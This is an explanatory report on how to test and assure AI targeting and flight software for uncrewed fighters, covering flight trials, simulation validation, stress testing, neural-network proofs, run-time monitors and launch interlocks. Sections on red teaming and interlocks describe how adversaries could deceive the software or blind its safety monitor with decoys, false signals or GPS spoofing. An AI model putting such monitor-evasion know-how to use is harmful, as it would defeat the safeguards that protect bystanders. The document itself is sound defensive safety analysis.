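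For a fighter, whether test evidence remains valid after a software update probably depends on what has changed. Evidence that a missile separates cleanly from the jet should remain valid as long as the jet and missile stay the same and launches happen at the same speeds and angles. Evidence about a sensor's range should too. Evidence about identification is less secure, because retraining can make the software better at identifying one type of aircraft and worse at identifying another. Assuming that the new version is no worse with any type would be hard to justify.

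Keeping identification and manoeuvring in separate programs would help, since engineers could update the manoeuvring software without retraining the identification software. But some retesting would still be necessary, because a change in how the jet flies also changes the angles from which its sensors view other aircraft, and the identification software may not have been trained or tested on those angles.

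The X-62A shows how quickly a test record can go out of date. Kohler writes in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that engineers put another company's agent on the aircraft in HAVE HOLIDAYS, a test programme that ran alongside HAVE HEAT in April 2026. The aircraft will next get a new radar, more computing power and new data links. The 27 intercepts will remain useful evidence about the infrared pod and the agent that used it, but they will provide little evidence about another agent using the radar.

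### Flights and missiles

HAVE HEAT averaged a little over three intercepts per flight. At that rate, 3,000 trials would take about 890 flights and 60,000 would take about 17,800. The X-62A made 12 test flights in 16 days in December 2022. At that pace year-round, 890 flights would take a little over three years and 17,800 would take 65 years, and the software would have to stay unchanged throughout.

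Live missiles are even scarcer. The two American firings from CCA prototypes in 2026 were from different aircraft. Even if they counted as two clean trials of the same system, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 78%. But testers don't need to use up a missile to check the decision to fire, because that decision comes before the launch. They can disconnect the weapon, let the software decide, and record whether it would have fired. They can then use live shots mainly to test the launch and the missile's guidance, where engineers can predict much of the result from physics.

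An air force could collect many of the other trials cheaply by running the identification software on its crewed fighters during ordinary flights, disconnected from the weapons, and logging every aircraft it flags. If each flight met 20 airliners and friendly jets, fifty fighters could collect 60,000 encounters in 60 flights each. That is a feasible number of flights, although the encounters would not be fully independent.

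Most of those encounters would be easy ones, with airliners that keep to their routes and answer civilian radio queries. The air force would have to stage the harder cases, such as friendly jets that fly towards the fighter with their transponders off. At HAVE HEAT's rate, 600 such cases would take about 180 flights, or eight months at the X-62A's pace in 2022. Pilots could imitate a broken transponder or a careless ally fairly well, but they would find it much harder to imitate an enemy who has studied the software and is trying to make it shoot at the wrong aircraft.

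## What can simulation and hostile testing add to live trials?

Simulation lets testers run many trials quickly. According to Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, the company's agents for the X-62A trained on millions of simulated dogfights a day. At that pace, 60,000 encounters would take under two hours, and testers could include accidents that nobody would stage with people on board. But a simulator run without failures is evidence about combat only if the simulated aircraft, sensors and enemies behave like real ones. Test teams therefore replace simulated parts with real ones a few at a time and compare the simulator's predictions with the results.

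### From software to a live missile

In the first stage of testing, software simulates everything, including the aircraft, the sensors, the missile and the enemy. Engineers can repeat a run with only one detail changed, which makes this a good stage for finding faults in logic, such as an agent that keeps attacking after an operator has withdrawn permission.

Next, engineers load the software onto the aircraft's flight computers and feed them simulated signals. This can reveal timing faults that don't appear in a desktop simulation. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) describe a small interceptor drone whose learned software trained on 40 to 50 updates a second but received only 10 to 20 in early flights. Matching the rates was one of the keys to making the drone fly as it had in simulation. A ground test with the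 real hardware could have caught the fault before take-off.

In the third stage, a real aircraft fights opponents that exist only as data. It has to cope with real wind, engine lag and radio delays, but it can't collide with them. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* describes the same order for the X-62A, from software to hardware to flight. The programme skipped planned flights with smaller aircraft, which saved a year or more according to DARPA (2023). Skipping them was probably a reasonable risk with a safety pilot on board.

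Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes HAVE HEAT's intercepts as using an operational sensor against a live target. The intercepts therefore tested the sensor's ability to detect a real aircraft, which flights against a target that exists only as data could not do.

Flying with an inert missile tests the effects of its weight and drag, and its real connection to the jet. A live shot also tests separation, ignition and guidance, as in the CCA firings, but reveals little more about the decision to fire.

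Software should also have to meet set standards before it moves to the next stage. Before its agents flew the X-62A, Shield AI expected them to kill the opponent in over 90% of offensive matches and be killed in fewer than 10% of defensive ones. It also set limits for the flights, such as a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet. These are sensible standards for a dogfighter, but none of the published ones concerns holding fire.

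### Two real jets and two imaginary enemies

On 11 December 2025, the US Navy flew two real jets against simulated enemies at the Point Mugu Sea Range in California. The jets were BQM-177As, uncrewed aircraft built as targets, and Shield AI's Hivemind software controlled them. According to NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (2026), the two enemy aircraft and the F/A-18 leading the mission existed only on a computer network.

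The F/A-18 directed the jets to defend patrol areas. When the adversaries tried to enter, the jets "responded according to their mission tasking". Shield AI's press release, carried by ASDNews (2026), describes coordinated defensive manoeuvres and calls the F/A-18 "virtual" and the adversaries "constructive". In military usage, a person normally flies a virtual aircraft from a simulator, while a computer runs a constructive one.

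This arrangement let five aircraft take part in a fight while only two were in the air. The simulated enemies could press their attack without endangering anyone, and the Navy didn't need to find crews and jets to play them. The real jets still had to fly, communicate and coordinate under real conditions.

The Navy had also tested some of the parts beforehand. *Navy Demonstrates AI Autonomy on BQM-177A Target* (Naval Aviation News, 2025) reports that two BQM-177As flew in August, one to demonstrate the software layer that turns high-level commands into control movements and the other to test additional behaviours. Because the basic flying had already worked, engineers could have looked first at the coordination or the network if the December flights had gone wrong.

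NAVAIR writes that using stand-in aircraft ensures the system "can handle real-world conditions". That claim seems fair for wind and radio links, but not for identification. Neither account of the December event mentions a sensor that had to find the adversaries, a simulated shot, or other aircraft that the jets had to leave alone. Neither reports how many runs the jets flew or how many succeeded.

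### Predict, fly, compare, correct

Engineers gain confidence in a simulator when its predictions match real flights. Before a flight, they run the planned manoeuvre in the simulator, record how the aircraft should roll, climb and turn over time, and decide how large a difference they will tolerate. After the flight, they compare the prediction with the flight data and correct the model where it was wrong. They then test the corrected model's predictions on a new flight, because they can adjust almost any model to fit a flight they have already seen.

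The X-62A teams have done parts of this but published few measurements. SpaceWar's *ACE program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) quotes DARPA's programme manager saying that the first flights revealed "some differences compared to simulation-based results", but he did not say how large they were. Defence Connect carried a statement from the Test Pilot School's research director that flight data helps improve both the algorithms and the models of the aircraft.

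Shield AI also found that simulation and flight "do not match one-to-one". Pilots noticed that its agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, and suggested a rule that tied closing speed to range. Engineers added the rule to the agent's training, and precision and safety improved. The change didn't necessarily fix the simulator, which may have been wrong about other manoeuvres too.

HAVE REMY's engineers tried to make their agents tolerate an inaccurate simulator. Aerospace America reports that they trained dozens of agents in simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions, hoping that real conditions would fall within that range. The best agents moved on to more realistic simulators, and at least five flew on about half a dozen live flights.

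Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) mentions algorithms that monitored how closely agents reproduced their simulated performance in the air. This is a useful measure, but the paper gives no figures. Lieutenant James Wang, who took part, told Aerospace America about an agent that turned left by banking right and pushing the nose over, which left the crew floating out of their seats. The article doesn't say whether the simulator had predicted that turn. If it had, that would be good evidence that the simulator is accurate, however odd the turn was.

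### When a drone chases a bird

Van Hamersveld and colleagues' trials of an interceptor drone show that testers can learn little about a sensor from a good flight model. The drone's detection software draws a box around what it identifies as the target in the camera image. A filter estimates the target's position and speed from the boxes, and a neural network uses those estimates to steer. When early interceptions failed, the team couldn't tell whether the steering or the detection was at fault, so they gave the drone virtual targets, which its camera didn't have to detect. The drone passed through a stationary virtual target on five of six attempts and came within three metres of a moving one on four of eight.

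The team then flew six attempts against a real drone. On the first, the interceptor chased a bird or another aircraft, which its operators had also mistaken for the target. Three of the other five counted as successes. In those, pilots steered the aircraft apart at an estimated distance of three to eight metres.

The simulator included blurred boxes, missed detections and delays, but never a false detection. The network could not distinguish a real target from anything else the detector put a box around. Thousands more simulated interceptions would not have exposed this weakness, because the simulator contained no birds.

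After the flights, the team also found an error in the simulator's physics that had made turning about twice as hard as it should be. The drone had flown fairly well anyway, perhaps because its training had varied the aircraft's properties by up to 30%. Varied training helps an agent cope with simulator errors, so a successful flight may not reveal them. Testers need to compare detailed records of the simulated and real flights, as well as the results.

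Engineers can check a simulation of a fighter's aerodynamics against every flight, but simulated sensor images are harder to check because they also depend on the weather, the viewing angle and whatever else is in the sky. Engineers can test a radar model against aircraft they own, but they may have few measurements of enemy aircraft and must largely guess how an enemy pilot will behave.

### Searching for failures

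Most random encounters in a simulator go well, so testers who rely on them to find failures waste much of their computing time. Adaptive stress testing uses a second learning program to search for failures. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Adaptive Stress Testing* on prototypes of ACAS X, which warns airline pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend.

The second program chose how the simulated pilots flew when no warning was active. It searched for the most probable way to bring the aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. It learned from how close the aircraft came, so it could improve even before it caused a near-collision.

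A program that searched for near-collisions found them in 18 of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. Random sampling of the two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. The 18% is not a failure rate, because the program was deliberately steering the simulations toward near-collisions. A later prototype had a near-collision rate of about 1 in 5,700 across nearly six million simulated encounters from the same traffic model.

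For a fighter, the second program would search for wrong engagements, and it could set which transponders fail, which messages arrive late and where the radar has gaps. The method seems well suited to finding accidents like the one involving the USS Gettysburg, in which several faults coincided. The near-collisions that Lee and colleagues found rarely had a single cause.

The method can also compare two versions of a system. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters for cases where ACAS X failed and the older system it replaced did not. They found such cases in ten of the encounters, even though ACAS X was much safer overall. An air force could run the same search after retraining its software, looking for cases where the new version attacks a friendly aircraft that the old version did not attack.

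*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to software that predicts an aircraft's path. Adaptive stress testing found more failures than the baseline methods, and the failures it found were more likely to occur. But a search that finds no failures doesn't prove there are none, which a mathematical proof might do.

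### Turning failures into a rate

Importance sampling lets testers study a rare condition without simulating all the ordinary encounters around it. They simulate the condition more often than it really occurs, then give each failure less weight to compensate. If a condition *x* has probability *p*(*x*) in reality and *q*(*x*) in the simulation, a failure in that condition counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) of a failure. The estimated failure rate over *n* runs is

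(1/*n*) × the sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over all failures

Suppose that in 1 of every 1,000 encounters with non-hostile aircraft, a friendly jet with a dead transponder flies straight at the ships that the fighter is protecting. If the software wrongly attacks it in 2% of simulated cases, this condition adds

1/1,000 × 2/100 = 2/100,000

or 2 wrong engagements per 100,000 encounters. The limit of 1 in 20,000 allows 5, so the software still has some room for other mistakes.

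To get this estimate, testers could run 20,000 encounters, half of them with the rare condition, and expect about 200 failures in that half. Each failure would be weighted by 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the weighted total would be about 0.4 failures in 20,000 encounters, or 2 per 100,000. With ordinary sampling, testers would need ten million encounters to meet the condition 10,000 times.

A failure in the ordinary half would count about 1,000 times as much as one in the rare half. A single ordinary failure would add 10 per 100,000 to the estimated failure rate, enough to exceed the limit by itself. Even 10,000 ordinary runs without a failure would only give an upper bound of about 30 per 100,000, which is also above the limit, so ordinary traffic needs a much larger test of its own.

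The 2% failure rate is fairly precise for the simulator, since 200 failures in 10,000 runs put it between about 1.7% and 2.3%. But somebody has to estimate the 1 in 1,000 from other evidence, because running the simulation longer would not show how often the condition occurs in reality. If jamming silenced more transponders and the true figure were 1 in 100, the condition would add 20 wrong engagements per 100,000 encounters, four times the limit.

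Lee and colleagues had a good source for such figures, a traffic model based on extensive radar data from across American airspace. Even so, they judged that some of the sudden manoeuvres in the failures they found were rarer than the model implied. There are no comparable records of a future war. It may be more useful to ask how common the condition would have to be for the software to fail its requirement. Here the answer is 1 in 400, and commanders could judge whether a particular war might exceed that.

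### Trying to deceive the software

An enemy may create a rare condition on purpose, so testers can use a red team, an opposing team that tries to make the software fail. The team might use decoys that resemble targets, false signals, or changes to how an aircraft appears to a sensor. It should try to make the software attack harmless aircraft and ignore hostile ones.

The team needs to be independent of the developers, who are likely to test the tricks they have already thought of. It also needs time to watch the software and adjust its tricks, since the Pentagon's directive requires tests against adaptive adversaries. It would make sense to start in simulation, where attempts are cheap, and then try the successful tricks on real sensors. Some tricks will work only on simulated images, and others that failed in simulation may work in flight.

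Engineers learn about a particular weakness when a hostile testing team tricks the AI. If the team fails, they learn only that this team didn't find a weakness with the time and knowledge it had. Testers can't calculate an error rate from these results because the team doesn't choose its tricks at random.

The public trials include little hostile testing. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) calls the X-62A's simulated dogfight opponents of December 2022 "red-team agents", but it describes a contest of manoeuvre and does not mention deception. Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Prepares To Put Its CCAs To The Test* reports plans to test CCAs in an exercise called Emerald Flag, which could be a good place for a red team to work.

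Developers should not see all the test attacks in advance. *ASGARD* (2026) trained two defences against one kind of interference with a drone's control commands, then tested them on three other kinds. When the training attack was on pitch, the paper's own defence completed 77% of missions and crashed on 7%, while a rival called ARMOR completed 49% and crashed on 35%. When the training attack was on gain, ARMOR completed 31% and crashed on 57%. These results suggest that success against a familiar attack can be a poor guide to performance against a new one, although the tests did not involve air combat.

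### Learned agents against unfamiliar opponents

Many published scores for air-combat agents come from fights against opponents the agents also faced in training. In *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (2026), the best method eliminated the opponent in 94.8% of easy fights and 76.8% of hard ones. The opponents were the same in training and evaluation, so the agents could have learned how those particular opponents behave.

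*Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) describes that problem. One version of its agent trained only against opponents of fixed difficulty and won often, which the paper attributes mainly to overfitting, meaning the agent had learned to beat one strategy without getting better at fighting in general. The main agent fought 1,000 simulated battles from random starting positions against rival learned agents. That is a better test, although the rivals had trained against the same opponents and may have picked up similar habits.

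Performance can fall sharply when a target does something unfamiliar. Van Hamersveld and colleagues trained their interceptor drone mostly on chases from behind. In simulation it caught 83.3% of targets from behind, 57.6% head-on and 47.2% from a 45-degree approach. It beat two conventional guidance methods in most conditions, but not against targets flying in a straight line at 20 metres a second, which was partly outside its training. It caught 70.2% of those, while a simple rule that kept the drone pointed at the target caught 91.8%.

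An agent may also have to fly an unfamiliar aircraft if an air force moves the same software between uncrewed jets. *BVR Sim* (2026) reports on an agent that trained only with a simulated F-16 and then flew 960 fights in each of five aircraft against an opponent that followed fixed rules.

| Aircraft | Wins with flight controls adapted to the aircraft | Wins with the F-16's control settings |
|---|---|---|
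| F-16 | 52.8% | 53.1% |
| F-15 | 47.4% | 24.9% |
| F/A-18 | 22.0% | 1.9% |
| F-22 | 80.1% | 0.0% |
| F-4N | 32.5% | 26.0% |

The right control settings raised the average in the four unfamiliar aircraft from 13.2% to 45.5%. Engineers can make this correction because they know which aircraft the software is moving to, but they can't do the same for an enemy whose tactics they haven't seen. The experiment didn't test that case, because the opponent never changed.

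All these scores count wins or interceptions. A test of the decision to fire could use the same simulators, but it would need bystanders as well as opponents, and both should be new to the agent and its developers.

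## Can proofs and automatic interlocks rule out a wrong shot?

Tests only sample what a program does, but a mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated range. Engineers can prove that a jet's software will never launch a missile outside a permitted area or after a pilot's permission has expired, as long as the jet's position and clock readings are correct. They can't prove that it will fire only at hostile aircraft, because nobody knows how to define "hostile" in terms of radar echoes and heat images. An interlock, which blocks a launch unless stated conditions hold, can enforce the limits engineers can define. It can rule out shots that break those limits, but not a shot within them at a friendly aircraft that the software mistakes for a hostile one.

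### Why trained networks don't fit the usual checks

Civil aviation authorities generally expect makers of airborne software to follow a standard called DO-178C. Engineers first write requirements for the software, such as never retracting the landing gear while the aircraft's weight is on the wheels. They break each requirement into smaller ones, write code for them, and record which lines of code carry out each requirement and which tests check it. They must be able to trace requirements to code and code back to requirements, so that they can find missing functions and code that might do something nobody asked for. The standard requires more evidence for software whose failure would have worse consequences.

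This works badly for a trained neural network, which has very little code to trace. The program multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, typically sets any negative sums to zero, and repeats, so a single test may run every line. The network's behaviour depends on the weights, often millions of them, and no engineer can match a particular weight to a requirement. A network could pass every check of its code and still label an airliner as a bomber. Javorsek calls verification "straightforward" for systems of written rules and "unbounded" for deep reinforcement learning.

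Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, are writing a companion standard for machine learning, numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. It builds heavily on DO-178C. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes the standard's development process as W-shaped, or two Vs in a row. In the first V, engineers design the system and validate the design. In the second, they put it on the aircraft's hardware and verify it there.

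It is also late. In August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026, but the working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. A separate report on how well it fits reinforcement learning is due in June 2027, so the first edition may offer little guidance on agents like the X-62A's.

### Proofs about small networks

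The best-known proofs about neural networks are about ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft that is related to the ACAS X system Lee and colleagues stress-tested. ACAS Xu has 45 small networks. Each takes five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scores five possible instructions: a gentle or hard turn to either side, or no turn. The system issues the instruction with the lowest score.

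In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that can prove statements about these networks. One such statement is that the network never gives "no turn" the lowest score when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Testers could try a billion combinations of inputs in that range and still miss one that fails. Given enough time, Reluplex either finds such a combination or proves that there isn't one.

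Each network has 300 neurons. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, in which case the neuron is "on", or zero otherwise. If engineers knew which neurons were on, the network would reduce to linear equations, which computers solve easily. But 300 neurons can be on or off in 2³⁰⁰ combinations, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros.

Verifiers rule out most of these combinations by calculating ranges. Suppose a neuron computes 2*x* − *y*, where *x* is between 0 and 1 and *y* is between 3 and 4. The result is between −4 and −1, so the neuron is always off, and the verifier can ignore the half of the combinations in which it is on. If the ranges don't settle the answer, the verifier splits the problem into smaller parts, for example one with a neuron on and one with it off, and calculates tighter ranges for each.

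Even so, the problem is NP-complete, as *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out. In the worst case, the time a proof takes may grow exponentially with the size of the network. The paper concludes that such proofs are out of reach for networks of more than a few thousand neurons, but an annual contest for verification tools suggests that this is too pessimistic, at least for narrow questions.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the ACAS Xu checks originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Contestants now get 116 seconds for each check. The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The problems came from 24 sets, up from 16 in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification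 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

In one of the 2026 sets, some control tasks with two to six variables require proofs that cover every state. A dogfight has many more variables, since the position, velocity and orientation of two aircraft alone can take 18 numbers to describe.

Tools can also prove some properties of much larger networks that label pictures, but the proofs cover only small changes to each picture. In one example from Ladner and colleagues, a network labelled 83.5% of its test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the pictures, a verifier also proved that the label would stay correct if every pixel's brightness changed by up to 2/255 of its full range. With changes of up to 8/255, a similar network labelled 57.2% of pictures correctly and had proofs for 35.5%. A ten-degree change in viewing angle or a wisp of cloud changes a picture of an aircraft far more than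 that.

The verifiers can be wrong too. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 contest gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such error, and an entrant with a late bug had 955. The runner-up, written in two months with an AI coding tool, had none on record. Many tools also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers. The organisers eventually want to require tools to output their proofs so that a separate, simpler program can check them. An air force should surely insist on such a check before relying on a proof to arm a missile.

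### "Hostile" has no specification

Many of the limits on a missile shot are easy to write as a formula. For example:

release only if the target is inside the permitted area, the time is before *t*, and the range is between *R*₁ and *R*₂

Every term in the rule is a number or a comparison of numbers, so engineers can prove that a program obeys it. They could do the same for rules about altitude, closing speed and the angle between the jet's nose and the target.

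Engineers can prove that the software follows a written rule, such as the earlier one that requires two independent signs of hostility, but not that every aircraft the rule labels hostile is an enemy. The data the software receives doesn't determine whether an aircraft is an enemy, since both sides may fly the same type of jet.

Even for simpler tasks, engineers struggle to specify what a vision network should do. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes a common workaround. Engineers assume that the network's errors stay within some bound, then prove that the rest of the system is safe if they do. The assumption can fail because a change of surroundings can make the network much less accurate.

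Peper and colleagues, funded by the Air Force Research Laboratory, developed a way to measure how far the assumption can be trusted in a new environment. They use data from one environment to build a model that includes a margin for error, and prove that the system behaves safely in that model with at least a given probability. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate how likely the model is to still fit. They might conclude, for instance, that there is a 90% chance that the system is safe at least 99% of the time. The first figure falls if the environment has changed too much.

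An air force could use this to detect that a proof based on flights over California doesn't apply over the Persian Gulf. But the tests so far involved only an artificial navigation task and a simulated car that has to climb a hill. The method also needs data from the new place, labeled with the right answers. It is easy to label a car's position, but it may be impossible to establish which side passing aircraft are on during a war.

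Another approach is to generate the camera images. Ladner and colleagues include a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. To make a proof feasible, researchers joined it to a second network that generates the camera's view from four numbers, two for where the aircraft is and two for variations in the scene. A verifier can then cover every view the second network can generate.

Engineers might do something similar with simulated radar echoes of an F/A-18, and prove that the software never labels any of them hostile. The proof would be valuable, but it would cover simulated echoes. It would also cover a real F/A-18, with an unusual load under its wings and a jammer nearby, only if the simulator were accurate enough.

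### Overriding software at the last moment

Engineers can limit what complex software does without proving anything about it. In run-time assurance, a much simpler monitor calculates whether the aircraft could still recover if it carried out the action the complex software proposes. The monitor allows the action if recovery would be possible; otherwise, a simple backup takes over until the danger has passed. The X-62A's safety trips work on this principle, with a human pilot as the final backup.

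Javorsek's rule for flight tests explains why the arrangement matters. Testers who can't predict what a system will do should fly it only if something bounds its outputs with physical certainty. Otherwise they should redesign the system or the test.

The best-established example on a fighter is Auto GCAS, the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it locates the jet by GPS and inertial navigation, then builds a profile of the highest points ahead. It constantly calculates the path the jet would follow if it began to recover now. When that path is about to touch the profile, the system takes control and flies the recovery. It returns control at a safe altitude, as Asia Times reports, and the pilot can override it.

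Auto GCAS recovers a diving jet the same way whether the pilot is unconscious, distracted or lost. AFRL says it acts only at the last instant, which presumably keeps it from interrupting pilots who fly low on purpose. The pilots' website Fighter Sweep describes a case in which it took over from a student at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. The jet could have fallen from 17,000 feet to the ground in about 15 seconds.

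Air Combat Command reports that testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. If the recoveries were independent, the formula for a clean run gives a failure rate below about 1 in 560 with 95% confidence. By 2016 the system was on more than 600 F-16s. Before it entered service, DefenceTalk published a forecast that it would save 14 F-16s and 10 people over the life of the fleet. According to an undated Lockheed Martin count reproduced by Defence Blog, it has already saved 10 pilots and nine F-16s.

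That is an excellent record, though a count of saves leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. The record is also good evidence that pilots and commanders will accept a machine that overrides a human if it does only one thing and does it well.

But the ground is an unusually easy hazard to guard against, because terrain is fixed and mapped, and one kind of manoeuvre avoids nearly all of it. Preventing a shot at a friendly aircraft is harder, because aircraft move and no map shows who is in each one. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American transport research report, assessed run-time assurance along with other methods and still recommended new standards and certification processes for AI in aircraft.

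### An interlock for a missile

A weapon is in one respect easier to guard than a diving jet, because the monitor only has to withhold the launch signal rather than fly a recovery. The table shows a plausible set of conditions for an uncrewed fighter, and the kind of wrong shot that each one would fail to stop.

| Condition | What the interlock requires | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Master arm | A person has switched the weapons on | Any mistake while they are on |
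| Permitted area | The target is inside the boundary and will still be there when the missile arrives | A wrong target inside the boundary |
| Target list | The target's track number is one that a person has approved | The tracking software has attached that number to another aircraft |
| Friendly positions | No known friendly or civilian aircraft is too close to the target | An aircraft that isn't reporting its position |
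| Expiry of consent | The permission is still current | The situation changes before the permission expires |
| Separate hardware path | The launch signal can reach the missile only through the interlock | False data that fools the interlock as well |

The other conditions depend on the last one, because if the agent's computer had its own wire to the missile, a fault in that computer could bypass every check. The interlock therefore needs its own processor, and ideally its own power supply and a physical switch in the launch circuit.

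Suppose a pilot approves an attack on track 14 for the next 60 seconds. After 40 seconds, the enemy jet crosses paths with a friendly jet, and the tracking software attaches the number 14 to the friendly one. The agent requests a launch five seconds later. The weapons are on, the friendly jet is inside the area, its number is on the list, and the permission is still valid.

Only the check on friendly positions can stop this shot. If the friendly jet last reported its position 10 seconds ago and flies at 250 metres a second, it could now be 2.5 kilometres away from there. The interlock has to block shots at anything within that distance of the last reported position, plus a margin for errors in the measured positions. This would save the friendly pilot, but it would also block many justified shots in a close fight, and an enemy who knew the rule could avoid being shot at by staying within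 2.5 kilometres of an airliner. More frequent position reports would reduce the distance.

A program that makes these checks could be short, and it needs no learned parts. Engineers could trace every line to a requirement, as DO-178C specifies, or prove formally that the program never passes a launch signal unless all the conditions hold. The proof would apply whatever the agent did, so it would still hold after each retraining. That is a big advantage over a record of clean trials, which a new version of the software can invalidate.

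Whoever approves the target list still has to identify each target correctly. The interlock could also block any shot at an aircraft that answers the coded query used to identify friendly aircraft, but this wouldn't protect a friendly jet that doesn't answer.

### When both fail together

Suppose the software wrongly requests release in 1 of every 1,000 encounters with non-hostile aircraft, and the interlock misses 1 in 100 of those requests. If they fail independently, the rate of wrong shots is

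1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

That is five times better than the earlier limit of 1 in 20,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of the software's errors have a cause that also blinds the interlock. It misses all of those errors, and 1 in 100 of the rest:

1/1,000 × (1/10 + 9/10 × 1/100) = 0.000109

This is about 1 in 9,200, more than twice the limit. A better interlock of the same kind would hardly help. If it missed only 1 in 1,000 of the other errors, the rate would still be about 1 in 9,900, and catching them all would only bring it to 1 in 10,000. To meet the limit with the original interlock, engineers would have to cut the shared errors from 10% of the total to about 4%.

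The same cause could make both the agent and the interlock fail. If an enemy feeds the jet a false GPS signal, the agent will misjudge the jet's position, and the interlock will use the same wrong position to check the area and the locations of friendly forces. An interlock that confirmed targets with the same infrared pod as the agent would probably repeat the pod's mistakes. It would be better to use a second radio receiver, position reports from another aircraft, or the coded query.

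Measuring how often the software and the interlock fail together is much harder. The software makes one wrong request per 1,000 encounters, so the interlock has to stop 95% of wrong requests to meet the limit of one wrong shot in 20,000 encounters. Testers could show this with 95% confidence if the interlock stopped 59 out of 59. But collecting 59 wrong requests would take around 59,000 encounters, about as many as testing the whole system directly.

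Testers could collect errors faster by causing them on purpose, with jamming, false signals or failures found by a search in simulation. An interlock that stopped all of these errors would deserve considerable confidence, but the 95% figure would hold only if the artificial errors resembled those that would occur in combat.

Safety analysts typically avoid the question by setting the probability of a software failure to 1 when they calculate the risk of an accident, according to a briefing at a conference of the NDIA, an American defence industry association. On that assumption, the agent requests a launch at every aircraft it meets, and the interlock alone has to achieve 1 in 20,000. This is far too pessimistic for most software, but it keeps analysts from multiplying two small probabilities and trusting the result.

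### Is it safe to hold fire?

A fail-safe machine ends up in a harmless state when something breaks. If a train's air brakes lose pressure, they engage and stop the train. The obvious equivalent for a weapon is to hold fire whenever the radio link drops, a sensor fails or the evidence conflicts. A jet that lost its link could lock its weapons and fly a planned route home.

This protects people only if the jet detects the failure, and the crew of the USS Gettysburg did not detect theirs. An uncrewed jet could test its equipment by querying a wingman whose position it knows. If the wingman doesn't answer, the interlock should treat every missing reply as meaningless.

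Holding fire can do harm when somebody is under attack. If an interlock had blocked the Gettysburg's missiles whenever the data link became unreliable, the two Super Hornets would have been safe, but the ship couldn't have used those missiles against a real Houthi attack then. Holding fire will often still be the better choice, because a wrong shot usually does more harm than a failure to fire when needed, but perhaps not for a jet escorting a pilot when an enemy missile is on the way.

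The enemy can also exploit the rule that every uncrewed jet holds fire when it loses its link, because one powerful jammer may stop a whole formation from firing. Letting the jets choose their own targets after losing the link seems worse, because an enemy could then use a jammer to trigger that mode when and where it wanted, perhaps when an airliner was passing.

One compromise is to let a permission remain valid for a short time after the link is lost. The jet could finish an attack that a pilot had already ordered but not start another. The time limit matters because an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second covers 15 kilometres in a minute. Five seconds may be too short to be useful under jamming, but after ten minutes the software would face a very different situation.

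The jet could also keep the authority to shoot down incoming missiles, which are often easier to recognise than hostile aircraft. But the US exempts such defences from senior review only if an operator can intervene. No operator can intervene when the link is down, so a jet with this authority would probably need the full review. Commanders would also have to accept that it might mistake a friendly jet for a missile, as the Gettysburg's crew did.

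A jet with its weapons locked can still dodge, release decoys, jam the enemy's radar or draw a missile away from a crewed fighter. The more it can do without firing, the less is lost by making holding fire the default.

### What the military safety standard requires

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out how American programmes should handle hazards of all kinds. It ranks safeguards by effectiveness. The best is to design the hazard out, for example by building a jet whose software can't choose targets. Changes that make an accident rarer or less severe come next, then engineered devices such as interlocks, then warnings, and finally procedures and training. For hazards that could kill people, programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone.

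For most hazards, engineers assess risk by combining the severity of an accident with its probability. *MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012) describes the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best" to determine, so it uses a different method for software. Engineers start with a hazard, such as a missile launched at the wrong aircraft, and decide how much control the software has over it. The degree of control and the severity of the accident together determine how much analysis the programme must do.

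The table applies this to a hazard that could kill someone. All three cases also require in-depth safety testing.

| The software's control over the launch | Category | What engineers must analyse |
|---|---|---|
| It can launch, and nothing can detect a mistake and step in | Autonomous | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| It can launch, but independent safeguards have time to step in | Semi-autonomous | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
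| It issues a command that an operator or other "control entity" must complete, with independent backups for each hazard | Redundant fault tolerant | Requirements, architecture and design |

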